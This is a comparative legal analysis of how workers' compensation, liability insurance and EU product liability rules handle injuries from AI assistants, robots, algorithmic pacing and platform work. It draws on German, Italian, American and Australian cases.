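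A claim would be weaker if the chatbot had led the worker into a task outside his job. For example, a warehouse clerk with no electrical training might follow a chatbot's instructions for repairing a fuse box, although nobody had asked him to. An employer might reasonably expect a clerk to help a colleague, as the sous-chef did, but not to do electrical repairs. In Germany the clerk could argue that he meant to serve the business by getting the lights back on. Such disputes may become more common, because chatbots make it easy to attempt jobs that people would once have left to a specialist.

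Working from home raises a different problem. Suppose the technician is monitoring factory equipment from his living room when the socket for his computer stops working. The AI assistant tells him the socket is isolated, so he opens it and gets a shock. The socket is his own, and he might have repaired it anyway.

The Bundessozialgericht's 2024 ruling suggests that German insurance would cover him. The claimant, a self-employed man with a passenger transport business, was working in his living room when he noticed that the radiators were cold. He went down to the cellar and turned up the thermostat. The boiler was defective, and a blast inside it threw a metal flap into his face and badly injured his eye.

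A Bavarian court refused his claim because it found that the essential cause was a defect in his private heating system. The Bundessozialgericht disagreed and held that the insurance covers accidents caused by a person's own belongings while that person is using them for work. He had also wanted to warm the house for his family, but that didn't matter because he would have turned up the heating for work anyway.

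By the same reasoning, the technician could recover compensation for an injury from the computer socket, but probably not for one from a kitchen light that he repaired during a break. The Landessozialgericht Berlin-Brandenburg (2025), a regional social court, refused a claim from a man who jumped out of a window to escape a fire during a work conference call. It found that he had jumped mainly to save his life, which it regarded as a private motive. The Deutscher Anwaltverein, the German bar association, notes that charging e-scooter batteries, unlike heating a workplace, had nothing to do with the man's job.

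The distinction is similar in Colorado. CIRSA, which insures local governments there, advises that personal activities at home with no link to the job don't qualify, but that risks "reasonably incidental" to the job may. According to a legal column in DGUV Forum (2024), German insurers will probably continue to decide such cases one by one. A record of the technician's question to the AI assistant could even help him by showing what he was trying to do and when.

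In the last variation, the assistant told the technician to test the circuit before touching it, but he didn't bother. On its own, this is carelessness, so he would still get benefits. Cover becomes doubtful if he broke a safety rule on purpose, and he has none if he meant to hurt himself.

Unlike a colleague's shouted warning, the software's warning may be saved as a timestamped copy, which gives the employer new evidence. But the copy proves only that the warning appeared on the screen. If the assistant adds the same warning to every answer, the technician may well have stopped reading it rather than deliberately defied it.

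### AI exclusions in liability insurance

Employers have other insurance that is much less secure. Commercial general liability insurance covers a business when outsiders, such as customers or visitors, claim that it injured them or damaged their property. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard US wording for these policies. It has introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI, for which PropertyCasualty360 (2025) gives a proposed effective date of January 1, 2026.

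| Form | Insurance it changes | Excluded if it arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Commercial general liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Commercial general liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

"Personal and advertising injury" includes harms such as defamation. Products and completed operations insurance covers injuries from things a business has sold or work it has finished.

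A workers' compensation insurer can't exclude injuries involving AI, because the law defines which injuries qualify. The insurer can charge a higher premium or refuse to insure an employer, but it can't sell a policy that covers injuries from forklifts and leaves out those from robots. In Germany, public insurers apply a national statute, so there is no private policy to add an exclusion to.

The liability exclusions use the phrase "arising out of", which is also part of the test American workers must meet to get benefits. Reading the phrase broadly helps workers meet that test, but it also makes an exclusion remove more cover. The insurance broker Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* warns that the CG 40 47 exclusion may apply even if AI was only one contributing factor.

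All three forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". The technician's assistant clearly fits this definition. The warehouse robot is harder to classify because it produces movements rather than text or images, though an insurer might argue that a steering command is a "response". Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that there is no leading case yet on how courts will read the AI exclusions.

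Nobody knows how many policies contain the AI exclusions, either. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the forms, could not say in July 2026 how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer, expects rapid adoption and told Insurance Journal that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the forms. But McMullin also thinks some insurers will cover AI for an extra premium, because broad exclusions could drive customers away. Policies without an exclusion may cover AI injuries because they don't mention AI.

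The insurer Berkley went further in 2025 with an "absolute" AI exclusion. It applies to directors and officers, errors and omissions, and fiduciary insurance, which mostly cover financial losses, so it has little to do with physical injuries.

If the technician's mistake also burns a visitor standing next to him, the technician gets his benefits whatever the factory's liability policy excludes, but the visitor has to sue the factory. If the policy contains CG 40 47, the insurer may refuse to pay, and the factory would then have to pay any damages itself. CG 35 08 could likewise leave the company that sold the assistant to pay damages itself, and that company might be a small software firm with little money.

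## The view that existing schemes leave gaps for AI injuries

A picker with a broken wrist or a technician with a burned hand has an easy claim, because each has an employer and suffered a physical injury at a definite moment. Much of the harm that critics expect from AI at work lacks one of these features. Working to targets set by software can wear out a shoulder over months without any accident. Constant monitoring can make someone ill without injuring them physically. A courier who takes every instruction from an app may have no employer on paper.

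A claim still depends on whether the scheme covers this kind of harm and whether work caused it. In *Who Is Responsible for Workplace Injuries*, a 2025 United Nations University essay, Letlhokwa George Mpedi and Tshilidzi Marwala write that most schemes focus on slips, falls and chemical exposures, and that AI risks don't fit neatly among them. They offer no claims data, and one of their examples counts against their view, since an Australian who tripped over a puppy fence while working from home won compensation under an existing scheme.

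Better support comes from the German accident insurers. *DGUV-Risikoobservatorium* (Klüser, 2025), an article in their umbrella body's magazine, describes personnel software that collects data on workers, often in real time, and leaves them less control over their work. The resulting pressure can cause muscle and joint disorders or exhaustion and make accidents more likely. So people inside the system accept that the harm is plausible, but this doesn't establish whether the system would pay for it.

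In Ohio, a worker whose physical condition falls into a gap may also be unable to sue the employer.

### Italy's lists

Faioli gives the most precise version of this argument, starting from Italy's lists of insured machines and activities. Under a 1991 Constitutional Court ruling, the actual danger of a particular job does not determine whether the insurance covers it.

AI could create gaps in such a system in two ways. It might control equipment that nobody thought dangerous enough to list, and make it dangerous. Or it might take over the employer's functions of directing, monitoring and disciplining workers, which is why Faioli calls it a "third element" between employer and worker. In that case the hazard is an instruction or a schedule, which a list of machines doesn't cover.

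Faioli adds that compulsory insurance could hardly cover a technology that EU law prohibits. The AI Act, for example, bans most software that infers workers' emotions. If Faioli is right, a call-centre worker who falls ill while monitored by illegal emotion-tracking software could have a weaker claim than a colleague monitored by a legal version. The employer's breach would then leave the worker worse off, which is hard to reconcile with no-fault insurance.

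The Italian lists are broader than they sound, though. The 1965 statute includes electrical equipment and any machine that its user does not power directly, so a warehouse robot or an office computer qualifies whatever software it runs. As for harmful instructions, Italy's Court of Cassation held in 2018 that the insurance can cover physical or mental illness caused by the way an employer organises work. Since a Constitutional Court ruling in 1988, workers have also been able to claim for diseases not on the official list if they prove that work was the cause. Much of the gap Faioli describes therefore comes from the difficulty of proving a claim.

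Faioli asks whether the open American definition of a work injury is better suited to AI. It probably is for sudden accidents, but American states have set their own limits for injuries that develop slowly.

### Strain from a machine-set pace

Suppose that software raises a picker's target from 250 items an hour to 320. In seven hours of picking she makes 490 extra reaches. After eight months, or about 160 shifts, she has made some 78,000 extra reaches and has a torn tendon in her shoulder. She is 52 and swims a lot, and such tendons also tear with age. (The case is invented, but the rise in sprains at Amazon's robotic warehouses during rushes makes it plausible.)

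She can't name a moment when the injury happened, so in Germany she would have to claim for an occupational disease. The German government keeps a list of these and can add a disease when medical research shows that certain work exposes a group of people to a much higher risk than the rest of the population. An entry normally names the disease and the exposure that causes it.

Some entries also have a threshold. For disc disease in the lower back, the insurers estimate the load on the worker's spine over a whole career with a formula that combines force and time. In 2007 the Bundessozialgericht set a minimum of 12.5 meganewton-hours for men. Below that, a claim normally fails without any discussion of the individual's back.

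Since April 2025 the German list has included damage to the rotator cuff, the group of tendons around the shoulder, with repetitive shoulder movements as one listed cause. But the entry requires intensive strain over many years, so eight months is unlikely to be enough, however fast the software made her work.

American states differ on whether they cover injuries that develop gradually. California compensates "cumulative injury" from repeated physical or mental strain and sets no minimum period. Ohio's test is whether the job creates a greater and different risk of the disease than the general public faces. Virginia's Supreme Court held in 1996 that gradual damage from repetitive motion did not qualify for benefits. The legislature then made an exception for carpal tunnel syndrome, a nerve problem in the wrist, but that exception would not cover a torn shoulder.

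Mixed causes are the harder problem, because no scan can show which reach tore the tendon or whether it would have torn anyway. A doctor can only estimate how much work contributed. Suppose the estimate is 40 percent work and 60 percent age and swimming. In Oregon the picker would lose, because work must be the major cause of an occupational disease. In California work only has to be one contributing cause, so her medical treatment would be covered in full, but any permanent disability award would cover only the 40 percent that came from work.

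She doesn't have to separate the software's share from the rest of the job, since picking is work whether or not an algorithm drives it. This counts against calling the gap new, as does the fact that typists and meatpackers had the same difficulty long before AI set targets. AI did not create the gap, but it could make the gap matter more by speeding up work in many places at once.

Legislators have several ways to help. German law already presumes that work caused a listed disease if the job exposed the worker to a heightened risk of it and nothing points to a cause outside work. German insurers must also recognise an unlisted disease if new research would justify adding it to the list. The list itself can change too, as the rotator cuff entry shows. But an employer can change a target overnight, while all of these measures depend on medical studies of groups of workers, which take years.

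Pacing software also produces better evidence than typists had. Under a California law that took effect in 2022, warehouse workers who think a quota stopped them from taking breaks or working safely can ask for a description of the quota and the last 90 days of their own speed data. This data can show how fast someone worked, though it can't rule out a cause outside work, such as swimming.

Employers worry about the cost of going further. Repetitive strain claims last longer, need more complex treatment and already influence insurers' underwriting, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Cumulative Trauma Claims Draw Increased Scrutiny Across Workers' Compensation Systems* (2026). The association represents companies that pay the premiums, and it gives no figures. Still, many people who have never worked in a warehouse have shoulder problems, and a broad presumption would make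 employers pay for many cases that work did not cause.

A narrower presumption could apply only when the employer's own records show a pace above some limit. Someone would have to choose the limit, but that is possible, since Amazon's Project Elderwand calculated one for a picking job.

### Mental injury without physical injury

Two more hypothetical cases show how much the rules on mental injury vary. A call-centre agent develops depression while working under software that scores every call and flags every pause. A data reviewer develops post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) after labelling violent and sexual material to train an AI model to recognise it.

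American lawyers call these "mental-mental" claims, because both the cause and the harm are mental. Ohio's scheme excludes nearly all of them, including the agent's. It does cover a psychiatric condition that follows from a physical injury, so if a driverless cart had broken her hand and the injury had led to depression, she could claim for both.

She can still sue her employer, but she would have to prove negligence. Ohio's Supreme Court decided in 1998 that the scheme does not protect employers from lawsuits over purely psychological harm, because it does not cover such harm.

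California covers mental-mental claims, but on strict terms. Events at work must make up more than half of the cause, and the worker must normally have worked for that employer for six months. She gets no benefits if a lawful, good-faith personnel action, such as a disciplinary warning, was a substantial cause of the illness.

That last condition could be a serious obstacle for the agent. Her employer might argue that the software's scores and warnings are personnel actions. She could reply that a warning no manager has read cannot be issued in good faith. The employer might respond that its managers chose the software in good faith, and it is not obvious who would win.

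Australia's federal scheme, which mainly covers federal employees, similarly excludes psychological conditions that result from reasonable administrative action taken in a reasonable manner. Scoring calls may well be reasonable, but flagging every pause might not be.

The state of Victoria went further in 2024 and excluded stress and burnout caused by events that are typical of the job, except for workers whose usual duties expose them to traumatic events. Lawmakers wrote this exception with emergency workers in mind, but the data reviewer could argue that it also covers him. The call-centre agent would struggle to qualify for cover, because being scored is now an ordinary part of call-centre work.

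New laws in New South Wales strengthen enforcement against psychosocial hazards (features of work that can damage mental health) while narrowing access to compensation, according to Cueto (2026) in *Mental health reforms shift risk for NSW businesses*.

The state's digital work systems bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, is a preventive measure. It defined these systems to include algorithms, AI, automation and online platforms. It required businesses to ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that allocating work through such a system did not put workers' health at risk, and to consider whether it led to excessive workloads, unreasonable performance metrics or excessive surveillance. It also let union officials inspect a system when they suspected a breach. The agent's employer could be prosecuted for breaching a duty like this, but the breach would not entitle her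 to weekly payments.

In Germany, an event counts as a workplace accident only if it happens within a single shift. A train driver who sees someone jump onto the track can therefore claim for the psychological effects. A data reviewer might also qualify if one particular video made him ill. If months of videos caused the illness, he would have to claim under the occupational disease rules, and PTSD is not on the list of occupational diseases.

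The open clause could help him. In 2023 the Bundessozialgericht held that insurers can recognise a paramedic's PTSD under that clause, because paramedics face traumatic events far more often than the general population. Data reviewers are an obvious next group to consider, but their claims would need evidence that their exposure has similar effects.

The agent has little chance of compensation in Germany. A regional court in Hesse refused a claim for illness caused by bullying in 2012, partly because bullying occurs in all kinds of jobs and no occupational group faces a special risk of it. Claims over monitoring software have the same problem, and it gets worse as the software spreads, because once most workers are monitored, none of them can say that their job exposes them to it much more than other jobs do.

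There is a reasonable case for keeping cover for mental illness narrow. Depression is common, it often has several causes, and doctors depend heavily on the patient's account of what those causes were. The claims are also expensive. The New South Wales government said in 2025 that psychological injuries made up 12 percent of the state's claims but 38 percent of the cost. If a scheme paid for every illness to which stress at work contributed, premiums could rise a lot.

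This argument is much stronger against the agent than against the data reviewer. The reviewer's employer knows what he watched and for how long, and reviewers are a small group. Several American states already presume that PTSD in police officers or firefighters came from the job, and they could extend that presumption to reviewers at modest cost. Courts can also sometimes interpret existing categories broadly. In January 2024 a Barcelona labour court ruled that the mental illness of a man who had moderated content for Meta's platforms was an accident at work.

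None of this applies to reviewers in countries with weaker schemes, and AI companies have outsourced much of this work to places such as Kenya.

### Platform workers

A bicycle courier follows an app's route, hurries to meet its delivery time and falls on a wet corner. This is a simple accident claim if he is an employee, but if he is self-employed, most schemes exclude him unless he has bought cover himself. He also has no other driver to sue and would have trouble proving that the platform was negligent.

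Employment status usually depends on control. Courts look at who sets the price and the hours, whether the worker can refuse a job, and what happens if he does. An algorithm can exert a lot of control without giving an order, though platforms say their workers are free to log off. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) report in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that ride-hailing drivers in a dozen countries said they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings. Both work for Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for stronger protection. They cite a European Commission estimate that platforms wrongly classify one in five of their workers as independent contractors.

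The EU's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), is meant to make reclassification easier. If a worker points to facts that indicate direction and control, the law presumes that he is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Those facts can include the use of automated monitoring and decision-making.

But the directive leaves a large gap for injured workers, because the presumption does not apply in social security proceedings unless a member state chooses to extend it to them. Statutory accident insurance is a branch of social security in countries such as Germany and Italy. The courier may therefore have to establish his status in a labour court before taking the result to the insurer. For contracts that began before December 2, 2026 and are still running, the presumption covers only the period from that date, so it would not help him with a fall in November.

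Many of the directive's rules on algorithmic management also protect self-employed platform workers. Platforms must tell these workers which automated systems they use and what those systems monitor. Platforms may not process data on workers' emotional or psychological state, and a human must make any decision to suspend or close an account. The health and safety rules, however, protect only workers who count as employees. Under those rules, platforms must assess whether their systems create risks of accidents, physical strain or mental harm, and may not put undue pressure on workers.

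Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law, and most are late. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline*, adds that unions fear some governments will use the change to weaken existing protections. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia were on time, according to the Hungarian journalist Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the rules.

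Simet and Bacciarelli found that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft by the day before the deadline. On the deadline, the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The Commission can take late countries to the EU's Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for its delay over a different directive. Until a country puts the directive into national law, a courier there generally can't rely on it against a private platform.

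Even a worker who is clearly an employee may not know who employs him. German food delivery relies heavily on subcontractors, a problem that Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) discuss in *Employees without Employers*. The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, has suggested requiring platforms to employ their workers directly, which Bronowicka and Kocher support. The less strict EU directive requires governments to give subcontracted workers the same protection as those with a direct contract, where appropriate by making the platform and the subcontractor jointly liable.

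Another solution is to stop tying accident cover to employment. Italy has required platforms to insure self-employed delivery riders with INAIL since February 2020, so the courier would be covered there regardless of employment status. Italy's rule also suggests that legislators can adapt a system of listed risks when they want to.

California did something similar on less generous terms. Proposition 22, which voters approved in 2020, keeps app-based drivers as contractors but makes the companies buy accident insurance for them. The insurance must cover at least $1 million in medical costs and pay about two-thirds of average earnings for up to 104 weeks. A driver who can never work again would do better under ordinary workers' compensation, which can pay for life. California's Supreme Court upheld the measure in 2024.

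Platforms object that full employment would raise prices and leave fewer people able to work when they like. This objection concerns wages, hours and dismissal as much as insurance, and the Italian and Californian schemes show that accident cover can be introduced before the dispute over employment is settled. When an uninsured courier breaks a leg, the cost still falls on him, his family and whatever public health system treats him.

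An international treaty now takes the same approach. In June 2026 the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for labour standards, adopted a convention on platform work that covers safety and social security, among other things, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). The convention applies to platform workers whatever their employment status, as Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193* (2026) explains, but it binds only countries that ratify it.

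## Whether the employer or the AI developer should bear the cost

The technician with the burned hand gets the same benefits whether the AI assistant misread a correct wiring diagram or his employer uploaded an outdated one. This is good for him, but it doesn't settle whether the employer or the AI developer should ultimately bear the cost.

Who bears the cost affects who has a reason to prevent the next accident. Suppose that thousands of factories use the same AI assistant, and that each year it wrongly tells 20 technicians, all with different employers, that a live circuit is safe. Each accident costs $50,000 in benefits, for a total of $1 million a year, and the developer could fix the fault for $300,000. (These figures are invented.) The repair is worth making, but no single employer would pay $300,000 to avoid one $50,000 accident. The developer has little financial reason to make the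 repair either, unless it would otherwise lose customers or have to pay for the accidents.

If an outdated diagram caused the accident, charging the developer would be a mistake, because only the employer can keep its diagrams up to date. With robots, another firm, the integrator, often combines the arm, sensors and software into a working installation. The arm and software may work perfectly, but the integrator may have mounted the scanner too high to detect someone crouching.

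### Suing an American employer

The exceptions to exclusive remedy, the rule that bars suits against the employer, differ by state. Most require conduct by the employer that is much worse than carelessness.

In Ohio, the worker has to prove that the employer intended to injure someone. The law presumes this intent if the employer deliberately removed an equipment safety guard. That rule might apply if a manager took the laser scanner off a robot because the scanner kept stopping the line. It is less clear whether it would apply if he only changed a software setting so that the robot stopped later. Ohio's Supreme Court reads "guard" narrowly, as a device that shields the operator from a dangerous part of the machine. An AI assistant that answers questions is not such a device, so the rule would not help the technician.

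New Jersey is somewhat more generous, because it can be enough there that the employer knew an injury was substantially certain. In a 2002 case, an employer had tied back the safety guard on a metal rolling mill for years and put it in place only when OSHA inspectors visited. The state's Supreme Court let the injured worker take his case to a jury.

Some employers also build the machines that injure their workers. California lets a worker sue an employer as a manufacturer, but only if the employer sold or leased the product to an outside firm that then supplied it for the worker's use. A company that builds robots solely for its own warehouses therefore keeps its immunity. Amazon makes many of its own robots, so a warehouse worker injured by one might have no outside robot maker to sue, though she could try suing a separate subsidiary or a parts supplier.

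### Suing the developer

Outside developers, robot makers and integrators have no such immunity. *Do more robots really lead to fewer workplace accidents?*, a student post from UNC School of Law, notes that injured workers may be able to sue robot makers as third parties. The worker can then claim full lost wages and compensation for pain and suffering.

But he has to prove that a defect or the developer's negligence caused his injury, and his own carelessness counts against him. Neither is true under the no-fault scheme. A jury could well blame the technician for a large part of what happened. American courts have not settled whether software counts as a "product".

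Suppose he wins anyway. The court awards him $200,000 after reducing the damages for his own carelessness, and his lawyer takes a third. He has already received $50,000 in benefits, so the insurer has a lien, which is a right to repayment out of the award. Without it, he would be compensated twice for some of the same lost wages and medical bills.

Ohio divides the money left after legal fees according to how much of the loss each side has borne. The insurer has paid $50,000 of a $200,000 loss, or a quarter, so it gets a quarter of the remaining $133,333. If the technician had settled the same claim for $100,000, the insurer would still get only a quarter of what was left, about $16,700.

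The calculation changes if the employer was partly to blame, for instance because it never trained anyone to check the assistant's answers. In Arizona, each defendant pays only its own percentage of the damages, and a jury can assign a percentage to the employer even though nobody can collect that share from it. The insurer recovers only the amount by which its benefits exceed the employer's share of the damages. If the employer was 30 percent responsible, its share is $60,000. That is more than the $50,000 in benefits, so the insurer recovers nothing.

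| Situation | Developer pays | Lawyer's fee | Insurer recovers | Worker's total, with benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lawsuit | $0 | $0 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Employer blameless, Ohio's formula | $200,000 | $66,667 | $33,333 | $150,000 |
| Employer 30% to blame, Arizona's rules | $140,000 | $46,667 | $0 | $143,333 |

The worker ends up with a similar amount in both lawsuits, but the insurer recovers a different amount, which changes the claim cost that can affect the employer's premium. Arizona's rule makes the careless employer's side bear the whole $50,000, which seems right. Many other states let the insurer recover as if the employer had done nothing wrong, so the developer may pay for a mistake it could not have prevented. In Illinois, which takes a middle course, a developer that has paid the worker can demand a contribution from a negligent employer, but normally no more than the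 employer owes in workers' compensation.

### Contracts that move the cost back

A contract can shift the cost of damages from the developer to the employer. The developer's terms of sale might require the employer to indemnify it, meaning to reimburse any damages the developer has to pay. The technician would still win his $200,000 from the developer, but the employer would then have to reimburse the full amount, even though no worker could have sued the employer for it.

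States limit indemnity clauses to different degrees. In Ohio, an employer's promise to indemnify doesn't cover injuries to its own workers unless the employer expressly waives its immunity. New York lets an outside firm pass the cost to the employer if the worker has a "grave" injury, such as the loss of a hand, or if the employer agreed in writing beforehand. A burned hand that heals would not be grave, so the firm could pass on the cost only if it had a written agreement.

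An employer that agrees to one of these clauses may not be insured against the liability. The standard workers' compensation policy excludes liability that an employer takes on by contract, so the employer would normally turn to its general liability policy, but insurers can now add the generative AI exclusion to that policy. A factory that signs the developer's terms could therefore end up paying the $200,000 itself.

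Employers can also agree in advance that their insurer will not seek to recover its payments from the developer (a waiver of subrogation). Large customers can probably refuse such terms or demand an indemnity from the developer instead, but a small machine shop that buys a standard subscription probably can't. Who bears the cost may then depend more on bargaining power than on who could have prevented the accident.

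### Robot lawsuits so far

Workers have won large sums from robot makers. In 1983, a Michigan jury awarded $10 million against the manufacturer Litton to the family of Robert Williams, a Ford worker killed by a parts-retrieval robot in 1979. The family argued that the robot lacked adequate safety devices. But that robot did not use machine learning, and neither did the robots in most cases since.

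In a more recent suit, a former robotics technician at Tesla's factory in Fremont, California, is seeking $51 million from both Tesla and FANUC, which made the robot. He alleges that in July 2023 he was helping to take the machine apart when its arm swung out and knocked him unconscious. The case was still at an early stage when the press reported it in September 2025, and no court had ruled on the cause. Tesla can raise exclusive remedy if it was his employer for workers' compensation purposes. FANUC can't, but it can argue that the way Tesla maintained the robot caused the accident.

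The Arizona case is closer to the problem of AI in public places. *Lawsuit says Arizona University Employee Struck, Hurt by Food Delivery Robot* (Carey, 2026) describes a 73-year-old parking attendant at Arizona State University who was on duty in 2023 when she came across a delivery robot made by Starship Technologies. According to the police report, she waited for it to pass and walked behind it. The robot reversed and knocked her down, then reversed into her again while she lay on the ground. She had a four-inch cut near her elbow and later complained of back pain.

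She is suing Starship, not the university. She alleges that the robot was defective and still in testing, and that an unnamed Starship employee who was supposed to monitor it failed to take control. Starship blames her own negligence, earlier injuries and a third party. The suit was pending in Maricopa County Superior Court in July 2026.

She could win her claim against the remote monitor without explaining the software, because she would only have to show that a person should have intervened and didn't. Starship's argument about a third party also matters because, under Arizona's rules, any percentage of fault the jury assigns to someone else reduces what Starship pays.

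### Recourse in Germany and Italy

German employers have stronger protection than American ones in some respects, as Giesen explains in *Robotik und Arbeitsrecht* (2018). Under sections 104 to 106 of the accident insurance code, SGB VII, a worker can't sue the employer for a work accident unless the employer caused it intentionally or it happened on the way to or from work. The same immunity covers a colleague who set the robot's program, and sometimes another firm's staff working with the injured person on a shared site.

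Gross negligence doesn't restore the worker's right to sue, but under section 110 the insurer can recover its costs from whoever was grossly negligent, up to the damages that person would have owed without the immunity. Section 111 extends this to companies whose directors caused the accident intentionally or through gross negligence. An employer that had never heard of a problem with the assistant probably wouldn't have to reimburse the insurer, but it would be much more likely to if it knew of two earlier wrong answers about live circuits and still told its technicians to rely on the assistant.

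The developer has no immunity. Section 116 of another code, SGB X, automatically transfers the worker's claim against the developer to the insurer, to the extent that the insurer's benefits cover the same losses. If the technician's figures were in euros, the insurer could recover €50,000 and the technician could claim the other €150,000 himself.

Giesen notes that if the employer was partly to blame, the German courts reduce the claim against the developer by the employer's share. Otherwise the developer would have to pay that share and couldn't recover it. If the employer was 30 percent responsible and the reduction applies proportionally to both claims, the insurer recovers €35,000 and the technician €105,000. The technician loses €45,000 because his employer was careless and he can't sue it. In Arizona, where the insurer's lien disappears in this situation, he would lose only $10,000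 before legal fees.

Recourse against employers is easier in Italy because ordinary negligence can be enough. If the technician's employer gave him the assistant without assessing its risks, INAIL could recover its €50,000 from the employer. INAIL can take over the technician's claim against an outside developer, much as a German insurer would.

An Italian employer therefore has more reason to check an AI system before using it, but more accidents end in a dispute about fault.

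### The new European rules on product liability

The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), number 2024/2853, makes claims against developers easier. It replaces a 1985 directive and covers products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. The original text gave the date as December 9, but the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed it.

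Countries still have to write the directive into national law. Germany published its new act on October 27, 2026, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* by the Austrian blogger Januschewsky (2026). Austria had not sent a government bill to parliament by December 4.

The directive defines software as a product, whether it runs on a robot or in the cloud, and treats AI developers as manufacturers. A manufacturer is liable even if it was not at fault, provided that its product was defective and the defect caused an injury. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A warning alone doesn't protect the developer from liability, because the expected safety also takes account of foreseeable mistakes, such as a machine operator losing concentration. If the technician was careless, a court can still reduce his compensation.

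The directive does not treat information as a product, and gives media files and e-books as examples. The developer could therefore argue that "the circuit is isolated" is information, and that wrong information isn't a defective product. The technician could reply that he used an AI system, which the directive lists as software, and that the system produced the answer by running. His argument seems better, but no court has yet had to decide between them.

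Proof is the larger change. The worker must first present enough facts to make the claim plausible, and the court can then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect in two other situations:

- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, which can include a legal requirement to keep logs.
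- An obvious malfunction caused the injury during ordinary or foreseeable use.

The picker could try to establish a defect by showing an obvious malfunction, because a warehouse robot that turns and hits someone's arm looks like one. Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if such defects typically cause that kind of harm.

Another rule, which could matter more for AI, requires the court to presume the defect or the causal link if the worker shows that it is likely and proving it would be excessively difficult even after disclosure. The directive's recitals, which explain its provisions, give machine learning as an example of a technology that can cause this difficulty. According to the recitals, the worker doesn't have to explain how the AI system works or why that makes the case hard to prove. The developer can rebut all these presumptions, so the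 worker can still lose.

Under the directive, a manufacturer also remains liable after the sale for defects that come from updates it supplies or from learning that it controls. If an update changes the product substantially, the product counts as newly marketed on the day of the change. A robot sold in 2024 could therefore come under the new rules if its maker replaced the route-planning software in 2027.

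Developers keep some defences, including one for defects that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover. They will surely use it when an AI behaves unexpectedly. The courts will have to reconcile this defence with the recitals, which weaken it by stating that a manufacturer remains liable for harm from a product it designed to be able to develop unexpected behaviour.

### Insurers and employers under the directive

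The directive lets anyone who has taken over the injured person's rights bring the claim, so an accident insurer can use the new rules too. This may matter more than the worker's own right to sue, because a public insurer has lawyers, sees many accidents, and can afford to bring a test case.

In Germany, the new directive may conflict with the rule that reduces an injured worker's claim against the developer by the employer's share of responsibility. Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability to the injured person doesn't fall because somebody else also contributed to the accident, although national law still governs how the firms divide the cost afterwards. The developer will argue that the reduction is part of that division, while the worker will argue that it breaches the directive by reducing his own claim. The 1985 directive contained a similar rule, so the dispute is not entirely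 new, but it could become much more frequent because the new directive makes claims easier to prove.

An employer can also be a manufacturer under the directive, whose definition includes firms that develop a product for their own use. It can also cover a firm that substantially modifies someone else's product and puts it into service, unless the defect is in a part the firm did not change. A factory that retrains the assistant on its own repair manuals might therefore qualify as a manufacturer.

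If it does, its own injured technician might try to sue it as a manufacturer. The directive forbids national law from excluding a manufacturer's liability, but German law excludes an employer's liability. However, the recitals leave social security schemes outside the directive's scope. I expect most courts to keep the employer's immunity, but the text does not make that certain.

The call-centre agent whose depression the German insurance would not cover might now also be able, in principle, to sue the developer of the monitoring software, because the directive covers medically recognised psychological harm. She would struggle to show that the software was defective, however, because her employer bought it to flag every pause.

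A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove fault in claims about AI, including claims against firms that use it. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal and did so later that year, though older articles often describe it as pending. The new product liability rules help with claims against developers, but claims against a careless deployer therefore still depend on national law.

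### Who controls the logs

In most of these disputes, the best witness is a computer record, and several firms may each hold part of it.

| Record | Usual holder | What it could settle |
|---|---|---|
| The technician's question and the answer | Employer or developer | Whether the assistant really called the circuit isolated |
| Wiring diagrams and other uploaded documents | Employer | Whether the assistant had correct information |
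| Software version and hidden instructions | Developer | Whether other customers had the same fault |
| Robot's sensor and movement data | Robot maker or employer | Whether the robot detected the picker |
| Scanner position and safety settings | Integrator or employer | Whether somebody had weakened a safeguard |

Snape warns that access becomes harder when several parties control parts of a system. Disclosure could also harm each of them, since the employer's documents might show gross negligence and the developer's might reveal a fault that affects every customer.

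The directive only partly solves this. It requires disclosure from the defendant but leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. A technician who sues the developer can use it to get the software version, but not the old wiring diagram from his employer. A presumption of defect helps him when the developer withholds its records, but not when the employer has deleted the records he needs.

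In Arizona, Starship gave the police video from its own robot, but Starship was also the company under suspicion. An independent copy would be stronger evidence, particularly if someone disputed whether the file was complete.

No-fault insurance can increase the risk of losing the logs needed for a suit against the developer. A simple claim may go through in weeks without anyone asking for the logs, and the system may have overwritten them by the time a lawyer considers suing. The insurer is in the best position to prevent this, because it hears about the accident early and has money at stake. It could request a copy of the relevant records as soon as it receives a claim involving a robot or an AI system, even before deciding whether to seek recourse.

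### Which firm should pay

The best argument for charging developers is that they can fix a fault everywhere at once. An employer can train its technicians to test every circuit, but it can't retrain the model. A developer also sees reports from many customers, while each employer may see only one accident. Faioli adds that rules based on whether the employer directly caused the harm may work poorly for highly autonomous AI, since the employer may have done nothing to cause a particular error.

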